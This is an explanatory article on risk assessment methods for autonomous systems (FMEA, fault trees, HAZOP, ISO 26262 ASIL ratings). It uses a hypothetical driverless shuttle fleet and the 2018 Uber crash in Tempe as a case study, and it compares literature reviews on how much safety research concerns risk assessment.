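# Advanced risk assessment for autonomous systems

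## What risk assessment is and how standard practice does it

Risk assessment is the part of safety engineering that involves working out, before any accident, how a system could harm someone, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be, and then judging whether the system may run. Engineers developed the standard methods for missiles, chemical plants, reactors and aircraft, and later applied them to cars. These fields have good safety records. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

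An autonomous system is a technical system that pursues set goals in uncertain surroundings without step-by-step human control. Examples include driverless cars, uncrewed ships, drones, warehouse robots and software agents. Since nobody can test such a system everywhere, its makers declare an operational design domain, the conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) in which they intend it to operate. For road vehicles, the engineering society SAE International defines six levels of driving automation. A Level 4 vehicle performs all driving functions within its operational design domain, while a Level 5 vehicle performs them under all conditions.

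As a hypothetical example, an operator runs a fleet of 50 driverless Level 4 shuttles on city streets. Each shuttle carries a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Two remote assistants respond when a shuttle requests help with a situation it cannot resolve alone. Each shuttle drives 100 km a day, so the fleet covers 5,000 km a day, or about 1.8 million km a year if it runs every day. The shuttles' operational design domain would specify the streets, hours and weather in which the operator allows them to run, and their top speed.

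### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm when combined with certain conditions in its surroundings. A shuttle that moves with its door open is in a hazardous state, but harm also requires a passenger to be in the doorway.

The word has a narrower sense under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. There a hazard is a potential source of harm that comes from malfunctioning behaviour. A shuttle that works exactly as built and still fails to recognise a pedestrian falls outside that definition. When Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, applied the standard to a system that keeps a car in its lane, they accordingly put perception failures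 and poor lighting out of scope. (A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases.)

Risk adds likelihood to hazard. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference with the ocean, which is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it but a much greater risk in a rowboat than on a liner. They reduce risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each line of the answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

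R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Much of industry uses a shorter formula, in which risk is probability times severity. Kaplan and Garrick find it misleading. For example, hard braking on the shuttles might bruise a passenger ten times a year, and a shuttle might kill a pedestrian once in a hundred years. If a bruise scores 1 and a death scores 1,000, the products are 10 × 1 = 10 and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The formula therefore rates the two risks as equal, but no city council would. The set of triplets keeps the two risks distinct. An analyst can also sort the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst, to get a curve of how likely damage is to reach any given size. Summing probability times severity over all scenarios gives only the mean of that curve. The formula is still useful for ranking a long list of roughly similar problems.

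Probability here means a degree of belief, which Kaplan and Garrick distinguish from frequency, the measured result of repeated trials. Frequencies calibrate the probability scale, so a probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. The distinction matters for anything new, such as a fleet that has not yet carried a passenger. The fleet has no accident frequency, but its assessors can still assign a probability to an accident and revise it as evidence comes in.

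The same paper answers an objection to the Reactor Safety Study, the pioneering American analysis of nuclear accidents. Critics had argued that any list of scenarios is finite and that the dangerous ones are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick reply that analysts can add a category called "other" to the list and estimate its probability from the evidence, including the fact that nothing in that category has happened so far. This helps less when a system is only a few months old, because such a short record provides little evidence. In a later paper for IAPSAM, an association of specialists in probabilistic safety assessment, Garrick still named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

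### The order of work

Under ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, an assessment has three steps, which Sheikh Bahaei and Gallina summarise in *Technical Report on Risk Assessment of Safety-critical Socio-technical Systems* as identification, analysis and evaluation. Identification finds and describes the risks. Analysis works out their causes, likelihood and consequences, and how well the existing controls work. Evaluation compares the result with the criteria for acceptable risk to determine whether anyone needs to act. In practice, the team starts with scoping, where it defines the system's boundary and records its assumptions. It ends with treatment, where it changes the design, adds a safeguard, narrows the conditions of use or gives up the project.

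The lane-centering study followed roughly this process. Becker and colleagues drew up a generic system, identified five vehicle-level hazards and rated each one. They then turned the hazards into five safety goals, traced how faults could violate them, and ended with 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones. ISO 26262 lets engineers choose their methods for finding hazards and tracing faults.

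### Three standard methods

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. Analysts start with a list of the system's parts or functions and fill in a worksheet with one row for each way a part or function could fail. Each row records what the failure would do to the rest of the system and how severe that would be, what could cause it and how likely the cause is, and which controls exist and how likely they are to catch the problem. In one row for the shuttle, the failure might be that the lidar returns no data, the effect that the vehicle loses its direct measure of distance, the cause a loose connector, and the control a self-test. Many teams then multiply scores for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection into a "risk priority number". With scores of 9, 2 and 3, the lidar row gets 54, but so does a frequent nuisance with scores of 2, 9 and 3, so Kaplan and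 Garrick's complaint about products applies again. The later columns also need a concrete design. Becker and colleagues had only a generic one, so they filled in only the failure modes, effects and causes.

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from one undesired "top event" back to its causes. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised it in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with the top event and uses knowledge of the design to trace what could cause it, and what could cause that, down to basic failures whose probabilities someone can estimate. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. Suppose the top event is "hardware failure leaves the shuttle unable to brake for a pedestrian", and either sensor alone is enough to detect a person. The event then happens if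 the brake controller fails, or if the camera and the lidar both fail. Suppose also that each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the brake controller 1 in 100 million. If the sensors fail independently, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities, which gives a 1 in 100 million chance of losing both. The OR gate approximately adds probabilities when they are small, so the probability of the top event is about 2 in 100 million per hour. The analysis also yields the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event, which here are the brake controller alone and the camera with the lidar.

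A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts with a list of the system's intended functions and a short list of guide words for the ways a function can deviate from its purpose: lost, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, in the wrong direction, unrequested, stuck. The team applies every guide word to every function and asks what the vehicle would then do. The result is a list of malfunctions and the hazards they lead to. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) applied this method to 55 functions of driver-assistance systems on a city bus and found 235 malfunctions that could lead to hazards. For cruise control, combining "keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead" with "more than intended" gives both excessive acceleration and excessive braking. Excessive braking is more dangerous on a bus than in a car because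 passengers may be standing. Two of the study's hazards do not arise on cars: moving off with the passenger door open, and stopping too far from the kerb for people with limited mobility.

None of these methods is new, and most are still in use. *Safety and Cybersecurity Assessment Techniques for Critical Industries* (Babeshko and Di Giandomenico, 2023) surveys 49 papers from 2018 to 2022 on nuclear plants, oil and gas, railways and autonomous vehicles. To assess safety, the papers mostly used modified versions of FMEA, fault trees and Bayesian networks (graphs of causes and effects with probabilities attached).

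### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

Once a team has identified its hazards, it must decide how much engineering effort to put into addressing each one. The parent standard for this is IEC 61508, which sets basic safety requirements for electrical, electronic and programmable systems across industries. It defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, with higher levels requiring more redundancy, stricter testing and tighter design limits. The National Academies report suggests, for example, SIL 1 for traffic lights and SIL 4 for the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft.

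ISO 26262 adapts this scheme to road vehicles, with Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) from A, the least strict, to D. A SIL involves only the probability of failure, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, whereas an ASIL depends on three judgements about a hazard in a particular driving situation:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death.
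- Exposure is the likelihood of being in that situation at all, from E0, incredible, to E4, high probability.
- Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time, from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable.

A table in the standard converts the three classes into a level. The part for the highest severity, S3, is below. QM ("quality management") means that the maker's ordinary quality process is enough.

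| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

Each entry drops by one letter for S2 and by two for S1. Adding the class numbers therefore reproduces the whole table: a sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

One hazard of the shuttle is an electronic fault that leaves it with too little braking as it approaches a street crossing with people on it. A vehicle of that weight can kill a pedestrian at city speed, so severity is S3. The shuttle encounters pedestrians for much of its working day, and the lane-centering study assigned E4 to situations that fill more than a tenth of operating time, so exposure is E4. Controllability is harder to rate. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for vehicles that may have no steering wheel or pedals, and adopted the most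 cautious class, C3, for Levels 4 and 5. The remote assistants do not improve controllability, because they respond to requests and a shuttle that has not detected its fault sends none. The sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D.

With a trained driver on board, the same hazard might get a C2 rating, which would make it ASIL C. The driver makes a large difference in real studies too. Becker and colleagues rated the hazard of steering too little and leaving the lane ASIL B for a car with an attentive driver and ASIL D for one whose driver has stopped paying attention. In the bus study, Becker and colleagues rated no hazard above ASIL C, partly because they assumed that professional bus drivers have better control. They warned that this assumption may not hold at Levels 4 and 5.

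The other two classes also require judgement. The bus study assigned ASIL C to excessive propulsion under cruise control but only ASIL A to the same hazard under automated parking, where speeds are low. Exposure depends on how narrowly the team defines the situation. A crossing in the rain at dusk with a cyclist alongside is rare, so a team can lower the rating by describing situations in such detail. Fixed routes can raise exposure. Driving over railroad tracks is uncommon for vehicles in general but may be an hourly event for a bus, and the bus study found no guidance on this in the standard. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) offers a method and example results to help teams reach consistent ratings, but it covers only collision hazards from systems that control a vehicle's motion.

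The standard gives each hazard the highest ASIL it receives in any situation. That ASIL then applies to the matching safety goal and sets how rigorously engineers must guard against the fault, for instance with redundant components or independent monitors. ASIL D is therefore a design requirement rather than an estimate of how often shuttles will hit people.

### What standard practice takes for granted

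These methods rest on six assumptions, which their users seldom need to question for a conventional machine.

- Someone knows the failure modes. An FMEA row begins with a failure that an analyst can name, and a HAZOP guide word only prompts the imagination of the people in the room.
- The parts are separable. FMEA takes components one at a time and works out the behaviour of the whole from them.
- Failures are independent. The fault tree above reached 1 in 100 million for the loss of both sensors only by multiplying, which is wrong if one cause can disable both. Babeshko and Di Giandomenico count this assumption among the main limitations of current techniques, next to the sheer number of components.
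- The environment fits on a list. The lane-centering study rated its hazards in 48 situations, which it built from speed, road type, driver manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians. As the National Academies report notes, the approach succeeds when the system operates in environments similar to those its designers considered.
- The design stays fixed. Worksheets, trees and ratings describe the version that the engineers analysed, and a software update can make them out of date overnight.
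- A human can step in. Controllability builds this into the rating itself, and much of the reassurance in the bus study comes from the professional at the wheel. The shuttles have nobody at the wheel, and their two assistants have 50 vehicles between them.

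## How complexity and adaptation hide risks from standard methods

All six assumptions can fail even when every part of a system works as built. The 2018 fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, is a good case study because the vehicle recorded enough data for investigators to trace the failure down to tenths of a second.

### The collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during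 the trip, and the investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the vehicle.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 107 m ahead. The SUV was travelling at 71 km/h, so gentle braking of about 1.8 m/s² would have stopped it within that distance. Over the next four seconds the software interpreted her as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
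|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object, alternating | stationary and left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
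| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

Two features of the design explain most of this table. The software used an object's class and earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Each time it reclassified the woman, who was walking steadily across the road, it treated her as a new object with no known movement. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, which, according to the NTSB, is why the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

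The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause to prevent false alarms from causing needless hard braking. During the pause, the system held back braking while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act, but it did not alert her. After the pause, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding 7 m/s² of deceleration or increasing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. Reaching maximum deceleration at that rate takes 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained even before the pause. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had looked down for five of the last six seconds, while her phone was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 63 km/h.

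The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking system. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, this system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. However, it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

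### What a component analysis could have found

Standard methods could have uncovered much of this. A HAZOP team that combined the function "classify an object" with the guide word "intermittent" would have had to ask what happens to path prediction when the class keeps changing, and an engineer who knew the code could have answered. People crossing between crosswalks were also a known hazard. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for them, and operators told the investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to account for pedestrians who might cross mid-block. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

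Other causes can be found only by examining the whole operation. The one-second pause was a reasonable response to false alarms, and switching off Volvo's braking was a reasonable response to interfering radars, if an alert operator covered for both. In the autumn of 2017, Uber also went from two operators per vehicle to one. A new tablet had simplified the second operator's job of logging events, and using one operator let the company run more vehicles. All three decisions relied on one person's attention, but separate worksheets for the brakes, the radar and the tablet would not show that dependence.

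Burton (2022), in *Safety assurance under uncertainty*, divides the causes of the crash into four layers. At the technical layer, the system failed to detect the pedestrian correctly. At the human layer, the operator failed to notice that the system was not working properly. At the management layer, Uber had inadequate processes and too little oversight of the operator. At the government layer, regulation of accountability for automated driving was lacking. The management and government failures help explain why nobody connected the three decisions. Uber's group had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of road testing, and Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing.

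### How the assumptions fail

Each row of an FMEA starts with a failure, and the Tempe crash had none to list. Burton treats the technical side of the crash as a case for ISO 21448, the companion standard to ISO 26262. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are limits of a function that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. An insufficiency does no harm until a circumstance in the surroundings, called a triggering condition, turns it into dangerous behaviour. In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road where the software did not account for pedestrians. An insufficiency can go a long time without showing up in accident statistics. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. In 33 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test vehicle, and none of the 37 involved striking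 a pedestrian.

Analysing parts separately works when each part affects the others weakly or slowly. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can respond, and feedback worsens it by carrying the effect back to its source. Suppose a shuttle stops at a junction because it cannot interpret a temporary sign. Cars swing around it on the wrong side of the road, the next shuttle meets oncoming traffic in its lane, and it stops too. Both shuttles have behaved as designed, yet together they have blocked the street, so a stop that is safe for one vehicle may be unsafe for the street as a whole. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, illustrate this with two incidents in San Francisco. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a street and blocked traffic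 for a couple of hours until employees moved them. That September, another stopped on streetcar tracks and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes. Neither incident directly injured anyone, but either could have delayed an ambulance.

The assumption that failures are independent fails on a larger scale in a fleet. Fifty shuttles all run the same program, so they share its flaws, whereas fifty human drivers make different mistakes. All of Uber's test vehicles of the Tempe model, including the 40 based in Tempe, used the same software and had the same flaw. Thieme and colleagues warn that autonomous systems might have fewer everyday accidents than the systems they replace and still have a greater potential for catastrophe. An ASIL does not capture this, because it rates a hazard in one vehicle and is the same whether one shuttle misreads a new road marking or all fifty misread it on the same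 morning.

The environment is hard to list in full because its conditions can combine in so many ways. Suppose the shuttle team describes the surroundings with 30 conditions that are each either present or absent, such as rain, low sun, roadworks or a cyclist alongside. There are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs of conditions, 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 triples, and 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations of all 30. At one minute per simulation, the team could run one test for each pair in just over seven hours and one for each triple in less than three days, but testing every full combination would take about 2,000 years. A thousand computers would cut that to about two years, but adding ten more conditions would multiply the work by 1,024.

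Most of these combinations are harmless and many cannot occur, but nobody knows in advance which few are dangerous. With conventional software, engineers can limit the problem by testing at the edges of each input range. Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, consider this difficult for AI because the space of possible states is so large and complex. Thieme and colleagues add that a small change in a scenario can make an AI-based system fail. A list of thirty yes-or-no conditions also leaves out order and timing. In Tempe, the system kept erasing the woman's earlier positions as it reclassified her, and such a list would not show that sequence.

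Behaviour can change after approval even if the design stays fixed. Software updates are the obvious cause, but people also adapt. If the shuttles always give way, pedestrians may learn to step out in front of them, and the team's original estimate of how often that happens will be too low. Logan, Rachunok and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, describe the same effect in flood protection. A model may show that a stronger levee reduces the risk of flooding, but the levee also encourages people to build on the land behind it, which exposes more of them in the long run. In Tempe, Uber had moved from two operators to one about five months before the crash, so its record from the years with two operators came from a different system. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call historical data an unreliable indicator of future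 risk when the system and its environment both evolve.

Human supervision tends to weaken as automation improves because people who rarely need to act stop paying attention, a problem known as automation complacency. While the SUV was moving, the Tempe operator spent 34 percent of her time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She was not alone in breaking the rules, as Uber's infrequent video checks had caught 18 operators violating its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Green criticises that ranking in *Death By Uber 4* and argues that 72 routine laps of the route had made the loss of vigilance inevitable, though one driver's behaviour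 cannot establish that. Whichever cause ranks first, an assessor cannot treat the probability of intervention as constant if every uneventful lap reduces it.

Operators may also lose skills they seldom use. According to Thieme and colleagues, the usual methods for assessing human error often do not account for this well, and may suit the simple, repetitive tasks that automation takes over from people. The C3 rating for the shuttles avoids this problem because it is based on the assumption that nobody can help, but the problem returns if the operator relies on the two remote assistants elsewhere in the assessment.

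### From complexity to uncertainty

Burton and McDermid explain in general terms why such risks are hard to see. They define a complex system as one whose behaviour emerges from interactions between its parts and which nobody would predict from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. Such complexity creates what they call a semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. The gap comes from an unpredictable environment, an unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from a person to a machine that lacks the person's understanding of context. A human driver who hears "don't hit anyone" knows that this includes people who cross in the wrong place, but Uber's engineers had to write that down and did not.

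The gap leads to uncertainty about the specification, the technology and the assurance. Specification uncertainty concerns whether the specified behaviour is safe in every reasonably foreseeable situation. Technical uncertainty concerns how the components will perform, for example when a classifier receives an image unlike any in its training data. Assurance uncertainty concerns whether the argument for safety is complete and valid, and whether it will remain so. The Tempe crash involved specification uncertainty, because the specification omitted pedestrians crossing mid-block, and technical uncertainty, because the system kept changing how it classified the pedestrian. Together these undermined the assurance, because testing against a specification cannot reveal situations that the specification omits.

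On this account, a system must be both robust against foreseen events and resilient, meaning able to absorb events that nobody foresaw. Burton and McDermid conclude that FMEA and fault trees no longer suffice for automated driving. They are also doubtful about System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method that examines control actions and feedback, because its published uses have mostly covered only the vehicle and its driver, not management and regulation.

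Their argument is conceptual. They do not run the competing methods on the same system and count what each one misses, and they leave the criteria for measuring a task's complexity to future research. Their account still helps assessors compare tasks. They expect less uncertainty from a function that reads speed-limit signs than from one that recognises pedestrians in a city, because reading signs is a far narrower task. An assessor can therefore direct effort to the functions whose specifications are most likely to have gaps.

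### How far different methods reach

Logan and colleagues sort methods by the kind of consequence they can assess. Tier 1 methods cover direct effects, Tier 2 methods also follow effects that cascade from one system to another, and Tier 3 methods also handle feedback and emergent behaviour. They illustrate this with a tsunami that destroys coastal bridges. A Tier 1 method can estimate the cost of replacing the bridges. A Tier 2 method can estimate how many patients will suffer because the roads to inland hospitals are closed. If one of the bridges also carried the power line to the depots that supply the repair crews, its loss would slow the repairs, and only a Tier 3 method can represent that feedback.

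The scheme also applies to the shuttles, although the paper's examples come from infrastructure. The operator needs Tier 1 to assess injuries in a collision and Tier 2 to assess the delay to an ambulance behind a stalled shuttle. It needs Tier 3 if stalled shuttles create traffic that stalls more shuttles and delays the crews sent to move them. A fault tree cannot contain loops, so it can reach Tier 2 at most.

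The tiers rank methods rather than risks, and the same type of method can fall into different tiers. A network model belongs to Tier 1 if it includes only direct damage, to Tier 2 if it traces disruption along the links, and to Tier 3 if it includes feedback and adaptation. Logan and colleagues also extend Kaplan and Garrick's three questions to seven. The new questions cover the period over which the risk applies, how interventions might change the system, which assumptions shape the model, and for whom the outcome matters. Uber most needed to ask the question about interventions when it removed the second operator. Logan and colleagues believe that most assessments in practical use stop at Tier 1 or a basic form of Tier 2, but they do not review existing methods to support this judgement.

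### Whether new methods are needed

Many specialists would rather extend the old methods than replace them. Thieme and colleagues report on a 2022 meeting in Dublin of 30 experts from industry, regulators and universities. The participants expected the foundations of risk assessment to differ little between autonomous and conventional systems. They considered current methods a good starting point and suggested adding new guide words. Based on the Tempe case, these could include "reclassified" and "too late". The participants also noted that assessors often overlook data from similar systems, such as the nuclear industry's long experience with control rooms. New methods take time and training to introduce, regulators have to accept them, and there are not yet clear criteria for when an existing method stops being adequate.

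Steimers and Schneider take a similar position on AI in workplace safety. They find established software safety measures only partly suitable, but they keep the standard risk management process, including tools such as FMEA and fault trees for identifying hazards. They mainly add monitoring after release, which medical device makers already do because they cannot test every interaction with the human body in advance.

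A more pointed objection is that many "emergent" risks are ordinary hazards that nobody looked for. The Tempe crash supports this objection. It was not emergent under Burton and McDermid's strict definition, because an engineer with the design documents could have predicted each step. The NTSB also wrote that Uber had failed to manage an "anticipated" risk. Safety engineers often use "emergent" more loosely, for any risk that arises from interactions between parts and can't be found by examining one part alone. The crash meets that definition, but so do many hazards that a diligent team could find in an afternoon. Calling such hazards emergent can become an excuse for not having done the analysis.

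The experts in Dublin asked whether scenario-based assessment is still workable when AI can fail in so many ways. The summary of the two earlier workshops in the series describes many existing methods as inadequate because they do not model hardware, software and people together.

Even a diligent team with an extended set of guide words would miss some risks. HAZOP compares a system's behaviour with a stated intention, but a neural network trained to recognise pedestrians has no detailed statement of what it should do. In Burton's phrase, the data serve as the specification. A guide word can prompt the team to ask what happens if the network misses a person, but it cannot reveal which combination of clothing, light and posture will cause the miss.

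Adaptation also remains a problem even if a team lists "operator inattentive" on its worksheet, as it can and should. The probability of inattention depends on how smoothly the automation has been running, how many hours the operator has already watched it, and how the company staffs its vehicles. An analysis done before launch cannot settle that probability, because it changes with the system's own performance.

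Better worksheets can also do only so much about interactions that extend beyond one vehicle or company. An FMEA of a single shuttle may find a software flaw without showing what happens when fifty shuttles encounter it together. Uber and Volvo at least knew that their braking systems conflicted, and they worked together to fix this after the crash. The shuttle operator's vehicles interact with the city's traffic signals, a mobile network and perhaps a rival fleet, but the operator may have no right to see how any of them work.

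## How much safety research is about risk assessment, and why

In one literature review that sorted research on autonomous systems by safety task, risk assessment tied for second place, well behind planning safe actions. One might expect it to rank first, because safety standards put risk assessment near the start of the work.

### Forty papers and five tasks

Müller, Jung and colleagues, in *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, searched two databases of engineering research for papers on autonomy and safety that appeared between January 2016 and early April 2020. They included 204 publications, then dropped those that focused on security, contributed too little to their research questions or repeated an approach they already had. They discuss the remaining 40 and assign each to one or more of five tasks:

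- Safe action planning (20 papers) means choosing actions that respect safety constraints, such as a path that keeps a vehicle clear of obstacles.
- Advanced risk assessment (12) means working out which dangers the system has to guard against.
- Model synchronisation and data fusion (12) means keeping the system's information about the world, such as its map, correct and up to date.
- Monitoring (9) means noticing and judging unexpected conditions in the surroundings or in the system itself.
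- Comprehensive decision making (2) means making decisions that people can interpret, so "comprehensible" would be a better name.

The numbers add up to 55 because some papers address several tasks. Half of the papers address planning and 30 percent address risk assessment, so Müller and colleagues' remark that most publications deal with risk assessment and safe planning is true only of the two together. Because the team dropped repeated approaches, the count reflects the variety of approaches more than the volume of research. Ten papers that apply the same hazard analysis to ten different robots could count as one.

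The ranking changes from one domain to another.

| Domain | Share for advanced risk assessment | Leading task |
|---|---|---|
| General approaches | 47.2% | advanced risk assessment |
| Ground vehicles | 16.7% | safe action planning (52.4%) |
| Ships and underwater vehicles | 12.5% | safe action planning (62.5%) |
| Aircraft | 0% | model synchronisation and data fusion (70.0%) |
| Smart manufacturing | 33.3% | advanced risk assessment and comprehensive decision making (33.3% each) |
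| Medicine | 0% | monitoring and safe action planning (50.0% each) |

These figures make more sense as shares of attention, where a paper on two tasks counts half towards each, than as percentages of approaches that address a task, which is how Müller and colleagues describe them. Percentages of approaches would add up to more than 100 in any domain where a paper addresses several tasks, but the five figures for each domain always add up to about 100. Also, 16.7% of the 14 papers on ground vehicles is two and a third papers, which is possible only if some papers count in fractions. Adding up the fractions across all domains gives risk assessment about 9 of the 40 papers, compared with about 16 for safe action planning and 7 for model synchronisation. Counted this way, risk assessment is alone in second place, with a little under a quarter of the attention.

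Risk assessment has an outright lead only among the general approaches, which are supposed to belong to no single domain. However, this group includes three papers about autonomous ships, which cover operators' errors in avoiding collisions, human error in maintenance, and the hazards of an autonomous ferry. If all three count entirely as risk assessment, moving them to the ship category would raise its share for risk assessment from 12.5% to 50%. The share among the general approaches would fall from 47.2% to about 30%, and safe action planning would lead there with about 41%. The 0% for aircraft is based on only five papers and excludes a drone monitoring system in the general group that estimates the risk of the current situation.

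### How other reviews arrive at other rankings

Other reviews have searched overlapping literature and reached quite different results. *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues, 2019) covers papers that combine safety, AI and autonomous vehicles. *Hazard identification and risk analysis of maritime autonomous surface ships* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers crewless and remotely controlled ships. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveys formal methods, which use mathematics to specify how a system should behave and to verify that it does. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews AI safety as a whole.

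| Review | Papers found | Papers kept | Largest group | Closest group to risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nascimento and colleagues | 4,870 | 59 | sensors and perception (21) | fault forecasting (5) |
| Tao and colleagues | 992 | 62 | hazards and risk (all 62) | the whole review |
| Azaiez and colleagues | 20,764 | 181 | model checking (130) | none |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 2,783 | 383 | applied algorithms | analysis frameworks (third) |

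Most of these differences come from what each team looked for. Cars use AI largely to interpret camera images and other sensor data, so a search for AI in autonomous vehicles brings in a lot of computer vision. Similarly, *Safe and Secure Autonomy by Machine Learning Techniques* (Hassani, Alidoost Nia and Ebrahimi Atani, 2026) reviewed 129 articles and found that reinforcement learning and deep learning were the most common methods. A search for formal methods finds model checking, in which software explores a system's possible states for violations of its specification. Azaiez and colleagues have no category for risk assessment, so their survey cannot show whether the subject is popular or neglected.

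Exclusion rules affect these counts as much as search terms do. Tao and colleagues removed papers on collision avoidance, path planning and decision algorithms because these mainly improve the technology and do not identify or analyse risks. That is reasonable for a review of risk analysis, but it removes much of the kind of work that ranks highest in the Stuttgart count. Of the 62 papers that remained, only 23 analyse the risk of the ship system as a whole. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose contribution applies only to one narrow field, which would probably rule out a hazard analysis of driverless shuttles.

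Researchers also disagree about what risk assessment is. In *Risk assessment in autonomous driving*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2025) treat work on motion planning and on uncertainty in object detection as relevant to their subject. For example, a shuttle's software might estimate the chance of a collision on each possible path and pick the safest one. Lu and colleagues could count a paper about that software as risk assessment, Tao and colleagues would probably exclude it as path planning, and Müller and colleagues could count it towards both tasks. Researchers can also miss papers that use different terms. Müller and colleagues were surprised to find so little on monitoring when so many researchers work on fault detection. Many of those researchers probably write about "faults" and never mention autonomy.

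The Stuttgart review is the only one of the five that compares risk assessment directly with other safety tasks. It puts risk assessment's share at roughly a quarter to a third, depending on how one counts papers that address several tasks. Because its search ended in 2020 and the newer reviews use other categories, the five reviews together don't show a trend.

### Why researchers study it

The explanations below are hypotheses, because counting papers in a literature review cannot establish why people wrote them. Some explanations fit the numbers better than others.

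Müller and colleagues offer two explanations for the amount of safety research on risk assessment. The first is that complexity hides the risks of autonomous systems, which makes advanced risk assessment indispensable. This is a good argument for doing the research, but it is weaker at explaining how many people do it. Müller and colleagues also argue that complexity makes interpretable decisions necessary, because an operator cannot otherwise predict what the system will do, yet they found only two papers on that task.

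Their other explanation is that risk assessment continues existing best practice. Researchers can start from a method engineers already know and adapt it to the special problems of autonomy, as the experts at the Dublin workshop suggested. This explanation fits aviation less well, since aviation has long-established safety standards yet scores 0% in the table. Müller and colleagues note that those standards cover hardware and software but not the intelligence that autonomy needs, so there may be less established practice to continue. With five papers, the zero may also be due to chance.

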